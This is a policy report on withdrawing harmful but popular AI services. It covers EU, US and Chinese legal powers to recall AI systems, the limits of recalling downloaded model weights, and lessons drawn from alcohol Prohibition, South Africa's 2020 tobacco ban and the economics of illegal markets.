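# Can a Popular but Harmful AI Service Be Withdrawn?

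## What counts as withdrawing an AI service, and who can order it?

Most people use artificial intelligence as a service, such as a chatbot, image generator or coding assistant, that a company runs on its own computers and offers over the internet. Some of these services cause harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the harms that concern lawmakers into six groups: false information, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic damage from automation, security threats and psychological injury. The injured person may be a user, such as a teenager who comes to depend on a chatbot, or someone who never used the service, such as a woman whose face a stranger has put into a pornographic image.

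Withdrawing an AI service means ending the supply of the service or one of its features, whether the provider chooses to do so or an authority orders it. This is routine when few people want the product. It is harder when a service injures some people but pleases many others, because satisfied users complain, look for ways around the block, or switch to a rival. Governments have faced this problem with alcohol, tobacco and gambling machines. Most AI withdrawals so far date from 2025 and 2026.

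*Large language models don't need a pause on research* (Sutcliffe, 2023), an opinion piece from April 2023, called for an immediate recall of ChatGPT and its competitors until their makers could prove them safe. Toyota had spent $3.2 billion recalling 8.1 million cars, but Sutcliffe argued that three companies would only have to take down software that was making them no money. This is still a fair account of switching off any service that runs on its maker's machines, but it counts only the companies' costs. It leaves out what users lose and what they turn to next.

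### The kinds of withdrawal

The maker of an AI companion (a chatbot designed or used for a continuing emotional relationship) can replace its model, the trained system that writes the replies, with a newer one. Users keep the app and their accounts, and little changes from the company's perspective, but a user attached to the old model's manner may feel that everything is different. Alternatively, the maker can keep the model and remove a feature, such as voice calls or sexual role-play.

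It can also close the service to one country or one age group, but how well this works depends on the accuracy of the location or age check.

A recall removes a product already in use until its maker has corrected it. Because the product is meant to return, somebody has to decide what counts as corrected. The widest measure is a ban on a whole category, which would cover every AI companion from every supplier, including products nobody has built yet. Only a category ban removes the nearest legal substitutes. Such a ban is hard to draft because its definition has to cover the harmful products and spare the rest. The European Union's 2026 ban on "nudification" apps, for example, came with a long recital to keep clothes try-on tools and medical imaging legal.

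People use "ban" for all of these, which leads to mistaken arguments because their effects differ. Users can easily switch to a provider's other models after it retires one, and a service blocked in one country still runs in neighboring countries.

### Why a hosted service has a switch and a downloaded model does not

A hosted service is an AI system that runs on the provider's computers. The user's phone sends each question to the provider's data centre, which computes the answer and sends it back. Because the phone cannot produce the answer alone, the provider can cut off certain accounts or countries by refusing their requests, or stop the service for everybody at once by refusing all requests. Other companies' apps that pass their customers' questions to the same model would then lose it at the same moment.

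Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor a regulator can shut down every copy. The weights are the numerical parameters set by training, stored in a large file. Anyone can download and copy the file, and run it on a powerful enough computer without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the original, by choice or under a regulator's order, and an authority can shut down versions that companies host for paying customers. Neither step stops the copies people run on their own computers.

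This difference now appears in EU legislation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and its recital 12 discusses providers "retaining effective control over AI systems", for instance through a web interface. Their safeguards can include monitoring and reporting misuse. Under the recital, when users get round the safeguards, a provider has to take only the corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. A recital guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself, and this one concerns a single prohibition, on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material. Even so, it shows that the legislature did not expect the same measures from providers that keep control of a system and those that release it openly.

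### Companies that can cut a service off

The provider can act most easily. Its terms of use normally let it retire a model or close an account, and it needs no finding that anything was unlawful.

Other firms have partial control. An app store can remove an app, which ends new downloads from that store but leaves the website up and, usually, the installed copies working. A cloud firm that rents computers to the provider can end the contract, which stops the service until the provider finds other machines. A payment company can refuse to process subscriptions, which deprives a paid service of revenue but has little effect on a free one. All of these firms act under contract, so a government that wants their help must either use a law or persuade them.

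Curl and Rozenshtein place such firms on a seven-stage chain from chip manufacturers to end users, and a law can intervene at any stage. They warn that interventions further up the chain are blunter. A cloud firm that drops a provider over one companion app also takes down that provider's homework helper.

### What European law allows

Among the large jurisdictions, the European Union has the fullest written rules for taking an AI system off the market, with mechanisms borrowed from product safety law. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the amended AI Act, defines "withdrawal" as any measure to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines "recall" as getting a system back to the provider, or "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it, so a recall covers systems that people already have. Switching off a chatbot in daily use would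 therefore be closer to a recall, even if the provider never intended to bring it back. From here on, this report uses both words in their ordinary senses, which are more useful for comparing cases, except when discussing the Act's own text.

The Act's definition of recall covers systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity, such as talking to a companion app. Read literally, the definition fits a hospital's diagnostic software better than a consumer chatbot. This probably matters little in practice, because authorities can also prohibit the supply of a system on the market, whether paid or free.

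Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, the first duty falls on the provider of a high-risk system (the Act's category for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices). A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. The duty does not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already regulate.

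National authorities already have powers, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure:

1. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product rules, has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and evaluates it.
2. If the system breaks the Act, the authority requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
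3. If the operator does not comply, the authority itself restricts or prohibits the system on its national market and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries' authorities must take suitable measures too. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the period is 30 days.

A regulator can open an inquiry because of risk, but it can issue an order only if it finds a breach. *Article 79* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the possible breaches: a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, shortcomings in the technical standards behind those requirements, and a failure of transparency, such as not telling people that they are talking to a machine. A recital in Springlex's online edition (2024) limits the procedure in the same way. A companion app that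 is not high-risk, discloses that it is a machine and avoids the prohibited practices therefore falls outside the procedure, however strong the evidence of harm. The prohibitions do cover some manipulation and some exploitation of vulnerable people, so a regulator could try to bring a companion app under them, but it would have to prove its case. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, prohibited practices and transparency failures are the only grounds of much use for now.

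The detailed powers come from an older law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020 (consolidated text, European Union 2024). An authority can order an operator to make a product compliant, withdraw it, recall it or render it inoperable. If the product poses a risk only to certain users or in certain conditions, the authority can instead require warnings or set conditions for sale, which gives a legal basis for something like an age limit. If a serious risk remains and nothing else works, the authority can require a website or app to remove the relevant content. If that fails, it can order internet intermediaries to restrict access. The law does not name app stores, but its phrase "information society service providers" plausibly covers them. The operator normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure is taken, and every measure must be proportionate.

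The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, is usually responsible for the largest chatbots, rather than a national authority. Since the 2026 amendments, it has had sole charge of most systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. OpenAI's ChatGPT is in the first group. A small companion app that uses another company's model generally is not, and stays with national authorities. The AI Office has all the market surveillance powers just described, including withdrawal and recall, but must notify the national authority concerned when it uses them. It can also accept binding commitments from a provider and close the case, or impose a penalty on a provider that defies an order of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

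Separately, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the supply of the model itself, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate", under the European Commission's *Article 93*. These measures do not retrieve weights that have already been downloaded. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

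Data protection authorities can also stop some AI services. Under Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation, they can ban a company from processing personal data, and a chatbot with user accounts cannot run without processing it.

### The United States and China

No American statute gives one federal agency a general power to recall AI services. The closest equivalent is in consumer protection law, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC can issue a cease-and-desist order after a hearing or ask a federal court for an injunction. In December 2023, it announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

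The legal definition of "unfair" is hard to meet when a service is popular. The FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company whose chatbot has millions of contented users can argue that their enjoyment outweighs the injury. European law does not explicitly weigh users' enjoyment and only requires, in general terms, that measures be proportionate.

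Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before listed software or technology goes abroad or to a foreign national, and can refuse to grant one. It can therefore restrict who may have a model for reasons of national security or foreign policy, without finding that the model harms its users.

Courts can stop a service, but they can also block a ban. Curl and Rozenshtein count over 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. They also report that federal judges blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws were so broad that they could chill parody and satire, which the Constitution protects. A ban on what a chatbot may say is open to the same challenge. Private lawsuits are less likely to force a withdrawal. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, finds very few legal remedies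 for unsafe AI products, partly because contracts limit the maker's liability and the maker can blame the human who was supposed to supervise the system. A plaintiff who wins usually gets money, which may persuade the provider to withdraw the product but doesn't require it to.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Separate rules now cover AI companions. Because of the filings, the regulator knows who supplies what before any dispute begins. For breaches that other laws do not already punish, the regulator can issue a warning and order a correction. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, the regulator can order it to suspend the service. If a service from abroad does not comply, the regulator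 can have the relevant bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. Someone who runs a downloaded model privately has nothing to register because they offer no public service.

### Four tests of a withdrawal

All these powers affect the supply of a service. Whether a withdrawal has worked depends on four questions, and it can succeed on one but fail on the next.

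1. Is the service unavailable? An ordinary person in the area covered should no longer be able to get it from the provider. This is the easiest test to check and, for a hosted service, the easiest to pass.
2. Has use fallen? Some people practise circumvention, which is continued use of the withdrawn service despite the block, often through a reseller who sells access where the provider or the state does not allow it. Others turn to substitution and move to another product. A drop in the provider's own user count shows neither.
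3. Has harm fallen? The measure is injuries, not accounts. It has to include the remaining harm, meaning whatever continues after the withdrawal, and the harm from the products users chose instead. If the heaviest users are the ones who find a way round, use can fall by half while harm hardly moves.
4. Has the result lasted? Providers bring products back, courts overturn orders, and new suppliers copy what the old one stopped selling. A count taken in the first month can look very different a year later.

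## What did bans on alcohol and tobacco do to consumption?

The United States banned the manufacture, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks during Prohibition, from January 1920 to December 1933. In *Did prohibition really work?*, also published by Skeptic, Blocker (2006) argues that the ban was a partial success. The legal industry collapsed. Blocker counts 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none a decade later, and the number of legal liquor retailers fell by 90 per cent. Prohibition did about as well as a ban can at stopping people from buying from lawful suppliers.

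Prohibition alone does not show that Americans drank less, because they could still get alcohol legally or from bootleggers. The law allowed people to keep alcohol at home for themselves and their guests, doctors to prescribe it, and churches to use wine. Growers could also sell grape concentrate, which buyers turned into wine at home.

### Counting drinks that nobody recorded

Governments usually know how much people drink from alcohol tax records, but these stopped when legal sales did. Economists therefore use proxies, which are figures that officials kept collecting and that tend to rise and fall with drinking. Examples are deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. Economists work out how closely a proxy moves with sales in years that have both figures, then use the proxy to estimate drinking in years without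 sales figures.

Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used mortality, mental-health and crime statistics to estimate how much people drank. They estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then climbed back to 60 or 70 per cent over the next several years. The ban's apparent effect therefore shrank from a 70 per cent drop in the first year to a 30 to 40 per cent drop near the end.

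They also found that drinking was almost the same just after repeal in 1933 as just before it. This suggests that the law had lost much of its force by then, since otherwise one would expect drinking to jump when the ban ended. But the test is weak because repeal came during the Great Depression, when many families had little to spend on drink.

All the proxies for drinking have faults. Cirrhosis usually follows years of heavy drinking, but the liver can partly recover when a drinker stops, so deaths may fall soon after a ban and rise only slowly once drinking resumes. Arrests for drunkenness change as soon as drinking does, but officers who wanted the ban to look successful could ignore drunks, and stricter officers could arrest more of them for the same amount of drinking. Deaths from alcoholism can rise because people drink more or because what they drink is more poisonous.

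*From Prohibition to Regulation* (Levine and Reinarman, 1991) reports estimates from a 1932 book by the economist Clark Warburton, who compared consumption in 1911–1914 with 1927–1930. Consumption per person fell by about 70 per cent for beer but rose by about 65 per cent for wine and about 10 per cent for spirits. Beer is bulky and hard to hide, so smugglers preferred whiskey. Total alcohol consumption still fell, because beer had supplied more than half of the alcohol. In Levine and Reinarman's table, which uses Warburton's estimates for the Prohibition years, Americans aged 15 and over drank 2.4 gallons of pure alcohol each in 1915 and 1.5 gallons in 1930, a fall of a little over a third. That is close to Miron and Zwiebel's figure for the later years, although the methods differ.

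Writers who cite Warburton's book sometimes report different totals for the fall in alcohol purchases. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls Prohibition a failure and gives his figure as only 20 per cent. The changes for each type of drink imply a larger drop, so the 20 per cent figure looks doubtful as a measure of total alcohol.

### How much of the fall did Prohibition cause?

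The estimates above compare drinking under Prohibition with drinking before it. They do not show how much people would have drunk without the ban, which explains much of the disagreement among economists.

Cirrhosis deaths are the clearest example of a decline that mostly came before the ban. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) shows that the death rate began to fall in 1908, fell faster from about 1916, and had almost reached its low point by 1919. It stopped falling in 1920, the year constitutional Prohibition took effect. The rate averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people from 1920 to 1933, against 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997. Earlier writers credited Prohibition with cutting cirrhosis by almost half, but they compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925 and so counted the decline before 1920 as an effect of the ban.

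Many states had adopted their own bans by then, but these laws do not explain the decline well. The decline was steepest in states where alcohol remained legal, including New York and Pennsylvania. Many of the states with bans also let residents import liquor. Virginia, for instance, allowed a quart of spirits every thirty days.

Dills and Miron tried to separate the effect of the national ban from other influences. They compared cirrhosis rates across states and years while allowing for the previous year's rate, alcohol taxes, income and the age of the population. They also included Britain's cirrhosis rate as a rough measure of changing attitudes to drink. They concluded that constitutional Prohibition cut cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 per cent. The individual estimates ran from a cut of 31 per cent to a rise of 21 per cent, so their range sounds more precise than the evidence allows.

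The estimated effect of Prohibition depends a good deal on when it is taken to have begun. Congress closed the distilleries in 1917 and the breweries in 1918, and a wartime ban on sales began in July 1919. If these measures count as part of Prohibition, some of the earlier fall should be attributed to it. Dills and Miron doubt that the measures mattered much, since Congress gave no money to enforce them and people could still drink existing stocks. They also point to other possible causes: falling immigration and the influenza epidemic of 1918, which may have killed people who would otherwise have died of cirrhosis. But they do not rule out that the wartime measures contributed.

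Data on arrests for drunkenness support a similar conclusion. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Dills, Jacobson and Miron used police figures collected by two rival campaign groups, one for Prohibition (up to 301 cities) and one against it (up to 599 cities). The two sets mostly agree. From 1923, arrests levelled off at 36 to 52 per cent below their pre-1918 average. But after adjusting for taxes, income, the share of young people and other influences, the economists estimated that Prohibition cut arrests by 20 to 30 per cent in 1920–1922 and by about zero in 1923–1925.

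The raw fall is well supported, but the adjusted estimate of zero is less certain. Neither data set covers more than fourteen years, and the model uses them to separate six national influences that were all changing at about the same time. The pro-Prohibition group's figures end in 1923, so their "later" period is a single year.

Miron (1999) concluded in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* that Prohibition had a "modest and possibly even a positive effect" on drinking, meaning that people may have drunk more because of it. Miron suggested that drinkers may not have cared much about price, that forbidding alcohol may have made it more attractive, or that prices may not have risen much.

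The first explanation concerns the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. Demand is inelastic when that change is less than one per cent. Dills and Miron note a widely quoted estimate that alcohol prices rose by about 500 per cent. With a moderate elasticity, that rise should have almost eliminated cirrhosis. Either the heaviest drinkers, who die of cirrhosis, hardly respond to price, or prices rose by less than the estimate.

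There is good reason to suspect the second. The well-known price comparisons ignore inflation, and prices in general rose by about 75 per cent over the same years. The Cato Institute cites a 270 per cent rise in the price of spirits, a figure from Irving Fisher, an economist who supported Prohibition. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly a doubling. Even without this adjustment, some sellers charged less than they had before the ban.

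### Drinking less and dying less

The public-health case for Prohibition rests on low alcohol consumption after repeal as well as on cirrhosis. Blocker notes that when tax records became available again after repeal, Americans were drinking 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol each per year, less than half the pre-Prohibition level. Consumption did not pass its old peak until the early 1970s. In a 1939 poll, 42 per cent of respondents said they did not drink at all. Blocker concludes that, because of the ban, part of a generation grew up drinking little or nothing.

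Levine and Reinarman report the same slow recovery from a somewhat higher start, 1.5 gallons in 1935, but they argue that state regulation after repeal kept drinking about as low as Prohibition had. Britain and Australia also reduced drinking in the early twentieth century by regulating sales. Australia's cirrhosis death rate fell by more than half between 1912 and 1933 while alcohol remained on sale. This comparison weakens the claim that America needed a ban to reduce drinking, though it does not show that the ban had no effect.

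Newer mortality studies are more favorable to Prohibition. In *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, Law and Marks (2020) studied the bans introduced between 1900 and 1920. They accounted for when enforcement began and for counties that were already dry, and found that prohibition significantly reduced deaths from alcohol-related disease and poor decisions. Dills and Miron had found little effect from state bans. These corrections may explain part of the difference, because counting a partly dry state as fully wet, or an unenforced law as a working ban, tends to understate a ban's effect.

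Repeal provides another test, because counties allowed alcohol again at different times. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2021), in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that infant mortality rose by 4.0 per cent in counties that allowed alcohol again and by 4.7 per cent in neighbouring dry counties, whose residents could drive across the county line to buy alcohol. They estimate that repeal could account for 26,960 infant deaths. If drinking during pregnancy caused the increase, many women had been drinking less under the ban, and cirrhosis figures would hardly reflect that.

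In *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2020), the same three economists also link repeal to a benefit, an 11.6 per cent fall in deaths from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes poisoning. Bootleg liquor often contained industrial alcohol, to which the government required manufacturers to add poisons. The Cato Institute quotes a count of 4,154 deaths from poisoned liquor in 1925, up from 1,064 in 1920. Jacks and colleagues still judge that repeal probably harmed public health overall in the short run, because the rise in infant deaths was larger.

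Drinking fell under the ban, most sharply at first and by perhaps a third in the later years. The ban probably caused only part of that fall, and how much is uncertain. Some people avoided harm because they or their mothers drank less, while others died from drink that a legal brewer would never have sold.

### South Africa's twenty weeks without legal cigarettes

South Africa banned sales of tobacco and vaping products from 27 March to 17 August 2020, during its COVID-19 lockdown, because the government expected smokers to fall more seriously ill and fill hospital beds. It gave smokers no help with quitting. About 30 per cent of the cigarette market was already illegal in 2017. The ban's effects are much easier to measure than Prohibition's because researchers could ask smokers directly what they did.

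van der Zee, Filby and van Walbeek (2022), in *When Cigarette Sales Suddenly Become Illegal*, ran three online surveys. The first, in late April and May, had 12,204 usable responses. The second, in June, had 23,631, and the third went back to 3,766 of the June respondents after the ban. About 9 per cent of smokers in the sample said they had quit. Those who continued cut their smoking by an average of 18 per cent between March and June, and 93 per cent of them had bought cigarettes during the lockdown.

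*A Media Analysis of the COVID-19 Tobacco Sales Ban in South Africa* reports that in an earlier survey, by contrast, only 12 per cent of smokers had bought cigarettes. That survey was taken in mid-April, two to three weeks into the ban. The samples differ, and many smokers were presumably still using up cigarettes they had at home. Even so, an assessment of the ban in April would have been far too favourable. The government soon allowed factories to produce for export, and newspapers reported that at least two-thirds of those cigarettes stayed in the country.

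The average price of a cigarette rose from 1.67 rand in March to 2.86 in May and 5.69 in June, then fell back to 1.73 in September. If the quitters had smoked an average amount, total smoking in the sample fell by about a quarter while the price more than tripled. This implies an elasticity of roughly 0.24, meaning that each one per cent rise in price reduced smoking by about a quarter of one per cent. Demand was therefore very inelastic, at least for a few months. Smokers knew the ban was temporary, and van der Zee and colleagues suggest that this made them more willing to pay high prices than to quit.

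Some respondents came through Twitter advertisements and others through emails to people who had signed a petition against the ban. The average respondent had smoked 15.5 cigarettes a day before the ban, compared with a national average of eight. Such a sample is likely to understate how many people quit because of the ban.

*Quitting behavior during the tobacco sales ban in South Africa* (van Walbeek, Hill and Filby, 2023) provides better evidence. It uses a few questions added to a telephone survey of 6,130 adults in November and December 2020. The survey drew on an existing national panel, so smokers had not selected themselves into the sample. Of the 737 people who had smoked before the ban, 90.5 per cent kept smoking cigarettes and 7.8 per cent quit (the percentages are weighted to match the population). By the time of the interview, 55 per cent of those who had quit were smoking again,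 leaving only 3.5 per cent of the original smokers who had quit during the ban and stayed off cigarettes.

The telephone survey was representative but relied on people's memory and reached fewer smokers, while the other survey had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Their quit rates are close, so the conclusion that about nine in ten smokers continued looks safe. The share of adults who smoked fell from 16.9 per cent to 15.3 per cent during the ban and was 15.4 per cent afterwards. The last figure partly reflects another 3.7 per cent of smokers who quit after the ban ended, and without a comparison group it is impossible to know how many would have quit anyway. In the 1990s, when the government was raising tobacco taxes steeply, the share of adults who smoked fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year.

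The lasting change was in which companies supplied the cigarettes. Before the ban, multinationals supplied 77 per cent of what the online respondents bought. By June their share had fallen below 23 per cent, because smokers bought whatever they could find. This was mostly brands from smaller producers, which had often sold at prices too low to include the full tax. In September the multinationals' share had recovered to only 64 per cent.

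The University of Cape Town's *South Africa's illicit cigarette trade is booming* puts the illegal share of the market at about 60 per cent in 2021, up from 30 per cent before the pandemic, and attributes the rise to the tobacco ban. Polity (2026) reports that very cheap local cigarettes began to spread in 2010 and that the tax authority disbanded its specialist enforcement units between 2014 and 2018. The ban probably sped up a decline in control over the illegal trade that had begun years earlier.

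Van der Zee and colleagues argue that a large tax increase would have reduced smoking about as much as the ban did and brought in revenue. This is plausible, but nearly a third of the market was already untaxed, so many smokers could have avoided the tax the same way they avoided the ban.

### From drink and cigarettes to software

Many South Africans kept smoking and many Americans kept drinking after legal sales stopped. Smoking fell by about a quarter among the South Africans who answered the online surveys, while American drinking fell by perhaps 70 per cent at first. One possible reason for the difference is how long people expected each ban to last. South African smokers knew that theirs was temporary, but Americans in 1920 faced a constitutional amendment, and none had ever been repealed.

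Some of this experience applies poorly to AI. Anyone with sugar and yeast can make alcohol, and smokers can stockpile cigarettes. Users cannot make or stockpile a hosted service, so its provider can end the use of that exact product far more completely than any police force ended drinking. People who have downloaded a model's weights, however, can keep running it, much as home brewers can keep making alcohol.

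Even without a black market, withdrawing an AI service may not reduce how much people use AI. Bans on alcohol and tobacco reduced consumption partly by making the product expensive and hard to get, but a person who loses one chatbot may find another within minutes, legally and for free. The closer parallel is therefore how South African smokers switched brands, not how many quit. Smokers who lost their usual brand moved to less supervised suppliers, and some stayed with them after the old brand returned.

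Addiction is another difference. Nicotine makes a large share of its users physically dependent, but there is no reason to assume the same of people who use a chatbot for homework or recipes, and they may give it up easily. Regulators are most concerned about users who are strongly attached to an AI companion, and these users may be comparable to heavy drinkers.

Closing an AI service would create almost the same measurement problem as banning alcohol. Tax records disappeared with the legal liquor trade, and a provider's usage logs stop when it closes a service. To learn whether people were better off, an authority would need to survey users before the closure, follow them for at least a year, and compare them with people in a place where the service stayed open. South Africa's telephone survey had data from before the ban only because a research team had interviewed the same panel in 2017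 for other reasons.

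## Why does enforcement become so costly when demand persists?

The South African smokers who answered the online surveys smoked less during the ban, but prices rose so much that together they spent over twice as much on cigarettes as before, and the money went to illegal sellers. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) presents an economic model that explains why this happens and when a ban is worth its cost. Its main example is the American war on drugs, but the model covers any product that a state tries to suppress by punishing sellers.

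### How policing raises the price

Suppose a legal seller can produce and deliver one unit of a product for $10. Competition keeps the price close to that. After a ban, a seller who carries on has to hide from the police, replace the goods they seize and risk punishment. Becker and colleagues combine these costs in an equation for the new price:

P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

Here c is the legal cost of a unit, A is what the seller spends on hiding it, and F is the punishment for each seized unit, in money. θ (theta) is the odds of getting caught, meaning the number of units police seize for every unit that reaches a buyer. If the seller spends $1 on hiding each unit, police seize one unit for every twenty that get through (θ = 0.05), and the punishment is worth $9, the price is $12. More police work raises θ and therefore the price.

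What happens next depends on the price elasticity of demand. It is a negative number, because people buy less when the price goes up. In percentages:

- change in use = elasticity × change in cost
- change in spending = (1 + elasticity) × change in cost

If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, a 20 per cent price rise cuts use by about 10 per cent and raises total spending by about 10 per cent. Buyers who bought 1,000 units at $10 each would buy a little over 900 at $12, and their total bill would rise from $10,000 to nearly $11,000.

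Competing sellers earn just enough to cover their costs, so buyers' total spending equals the value of what the trade uses up in production, concealment, lost goods and time in prison. When demand is inelastic, a ban that reduces use by raising the price also increases total spending, which draws more resources into the illegal trade. The state spends more on enforcement too, because only part of its cost is fixed. The rest grows with the size of the trade and the number of sellers to punish, and the trade shrinks slowly when demand is inelastic.

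### How harmful does a product have to be?

A ban deprives buyers of a product they enjoyed, so Becker and colleagues compare the product's private value with its social value. The private value of one more unit is the price its buyer will pay. The social value is what remains after the government subtracts the harm to others. If a buyer pays $10 for something that does $6 of damage to other people, the private value is $10 and the social value is $4.

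Suppose that policing costs the state nothing. Even then, a little enforcement makes society better off only if

social value ÷ private value < 1 + (1 ÷ elasticity)

When enforcement removes one unit from the market, society loses that unit's social value, and the total cost of supplying the market changes. If demand is elastic, the total cost falls, and the saving can outweigh the lost value. If demand is inelastic, the total cost rises, so when the unit's social value is positive, society loses that value and also pays more to supply the remaining units.

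At an elasticity of −1.5, the right-hand side is one third. The $10 product with $6 of damage has a ratio of 0.4, so the government should leave it alone, even though the damage cancels more than half its value to the buyer. At −0.5, the right-hand side is −1, so each unit would have to do more than $20 of damage to justify enforcement. Becker and colleagues put typical estimates for illegal drugs near −0.5. They conclude that the war on drugs can be justified only if drug use harms others by more than twice what it is worth to users.

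| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Use after a 20% cost rise | Spending after a 20% cost rise | Harm needed, as a multiple of private value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | South African smokers, 2020 | down 5% | up 15% | more than 4.2 |
| −0.5 | Typical estimate for illegal drugs | down 10% | up 10% | more than 2 |
| −1.5 | Becker and colleagues' example | down 30% | down 10% | more than 0.67 |

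The South African figure covers only a few months. Demand for addictive goods probably responds more over years than over months, so short-run elasticities make a lasting ban look worse than it is.

Becker and colleagues assume many competing sellers with constant costs per unit, and a government that punishes sellers but not users. They also count punishment as a pure loss, which fits prison better than a fine that the state collects. If costs are not constant and sellers' output responds only weakly to price, enforcement is even less worthwhile, because a given rise in their costs removes fewer units. The model takes the government's estimate of social value as given, although people often dispute that estimate for AI.

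Another result that matters for AI is that, when demand is elastic, moderate enforcement can be worse than either leaving the market alone or policing it hard enough to end use altogether.

### Why a tax can reduce use more than a ban

A tax raises the price, as a ban does, but the government collects the extra money and can spend it on something useful. Under a ban, the same price rise compensates sellers for the cost of hiding and the risk of prison. If a dollar of tax revenue is worth a dollar to society, the best tax equals the harm that each unit does to others, however much demand responds to price.

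For the $10 product, that means a $6 tax and a $16 price. At an elasticity of −1.5, use falls by about half. A ban on the same product is not worth enforcing at all, so a sensible government would reduce use more with a tax than with a ban.

Sellers might operate illegally to avoid the tax. Becker and colleagues argue that the state can prevent this by threatening illegal sellers with enough punishment to push their costs above the taxed price. Buyers then prefer the legal product, nobody sells illegally, and the state pays only the fixed cost of maintaining the threat. This proof assumes that the state can make the threat credible, which South Africa could not do even before its ban.

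A ban is still justified when a product does so much harm that the government wants no legal use of it. An app that turns photographs of real women into pornography plausibly meets this standard. A ban also looks better if illegality itself puts people off, though Becker and colleagues admit that the evidence on this is unclear. They mention the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer's argument that bans can be easier to enforce than taxes because finding the goods is enough to show that someone broke the law. With a tax, investigators also have to prove that nobody paid it.

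Persuasion can work where policing does not because it makes people want a product less without raising its price, so inelastic demand is not an obstacle. For an illegal product, a persuasion campaign can be worthwhile whenever the product's social value is below its private value, if the campaign is cheap and people do not greatly dislike it.

### One known provider

An order to a single large AI provider avoids most of these costs. The company has offices, bank accounts and other products to protect, so it will normally stop supplying the service and has little reason to hide. The state has only one firm to watch, and if the service is hosted, it can end all use through that provider almost at once. The elasticity of demand affects how hard users look for an alternative, but it hardly changes the cost of closing the service.

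Britain's experience fits this. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children. In *Making life safer online*, Griffiths (2026), who directs online safety at Ofcom, writes that the Act covers more than 100,000 services and that Ofcom directly supervises 40 of the best-known. Griffiths adds that supervision can often bring change faster and with fewer resources than enforcement. Investigations matter most for services that have no intention of complying or try to avoid regulation, and Ofcom had opened nearly a hundred by May 2026. Most of this work concerns age checks and illegal content, so it is only indirect evidence about withdrawing a service.

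### Resellers, foreign sites and private copies

The model fits much better when other suppliers can meet the demand that a withdrawal leaves behind. Resellers and foreign sites compete with one another, can hide, and can start again under another name. Their costs are very low. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many AI models. The number of companies running models there rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and some open models had more than 20 providers. Open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of similar ability.

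Buyers on OpenRouter paid on average about $1 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that they sent to a model and $2 to $4 per million that it wrote. At those prices, a reply of a few hundred words costs less than a cent. Role-play, the use closest to AI companions, also relies mostly on less capable models. Users would not notice a 20 per cent rise in the cost of such a service. Unless police could cut sellers off from payments or advertising, they would have to multiply sellers' costs many times before higher prices deterred many users.

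The model applies least well to private copies. A person who runs a downloaded copy at home buys from nobody, so the state has no seller to punish and no price to raise. It could discourage this use only by penalizing users or making the use inconvenient for them, which would require finding out what people run on their own computers.

The elasticity of demand for AI is hard to estimate. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that offered the same open model on the same day and found that a 1 per cent higher price was associated with about 1.1 per cent less use. But this figure mostly reflects buyers switching between sellers, and partly reflects OpenRouter's software, which can choose a cheap seller automatically. Demand for AI as a whole is less elastic, because fewer people give up AI than change supplier.

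The elasticity of demand may be high for one withdrawn chatbot but low for chatbots in general. In the model, high elasticity makes a ban on one product look cheap to enforce, because users give it up readily. But if they switch to a similar product with the same fault, the harm continues. When all the rival products share the harmful feature, the lower elasticity for the whole category is the better guide.

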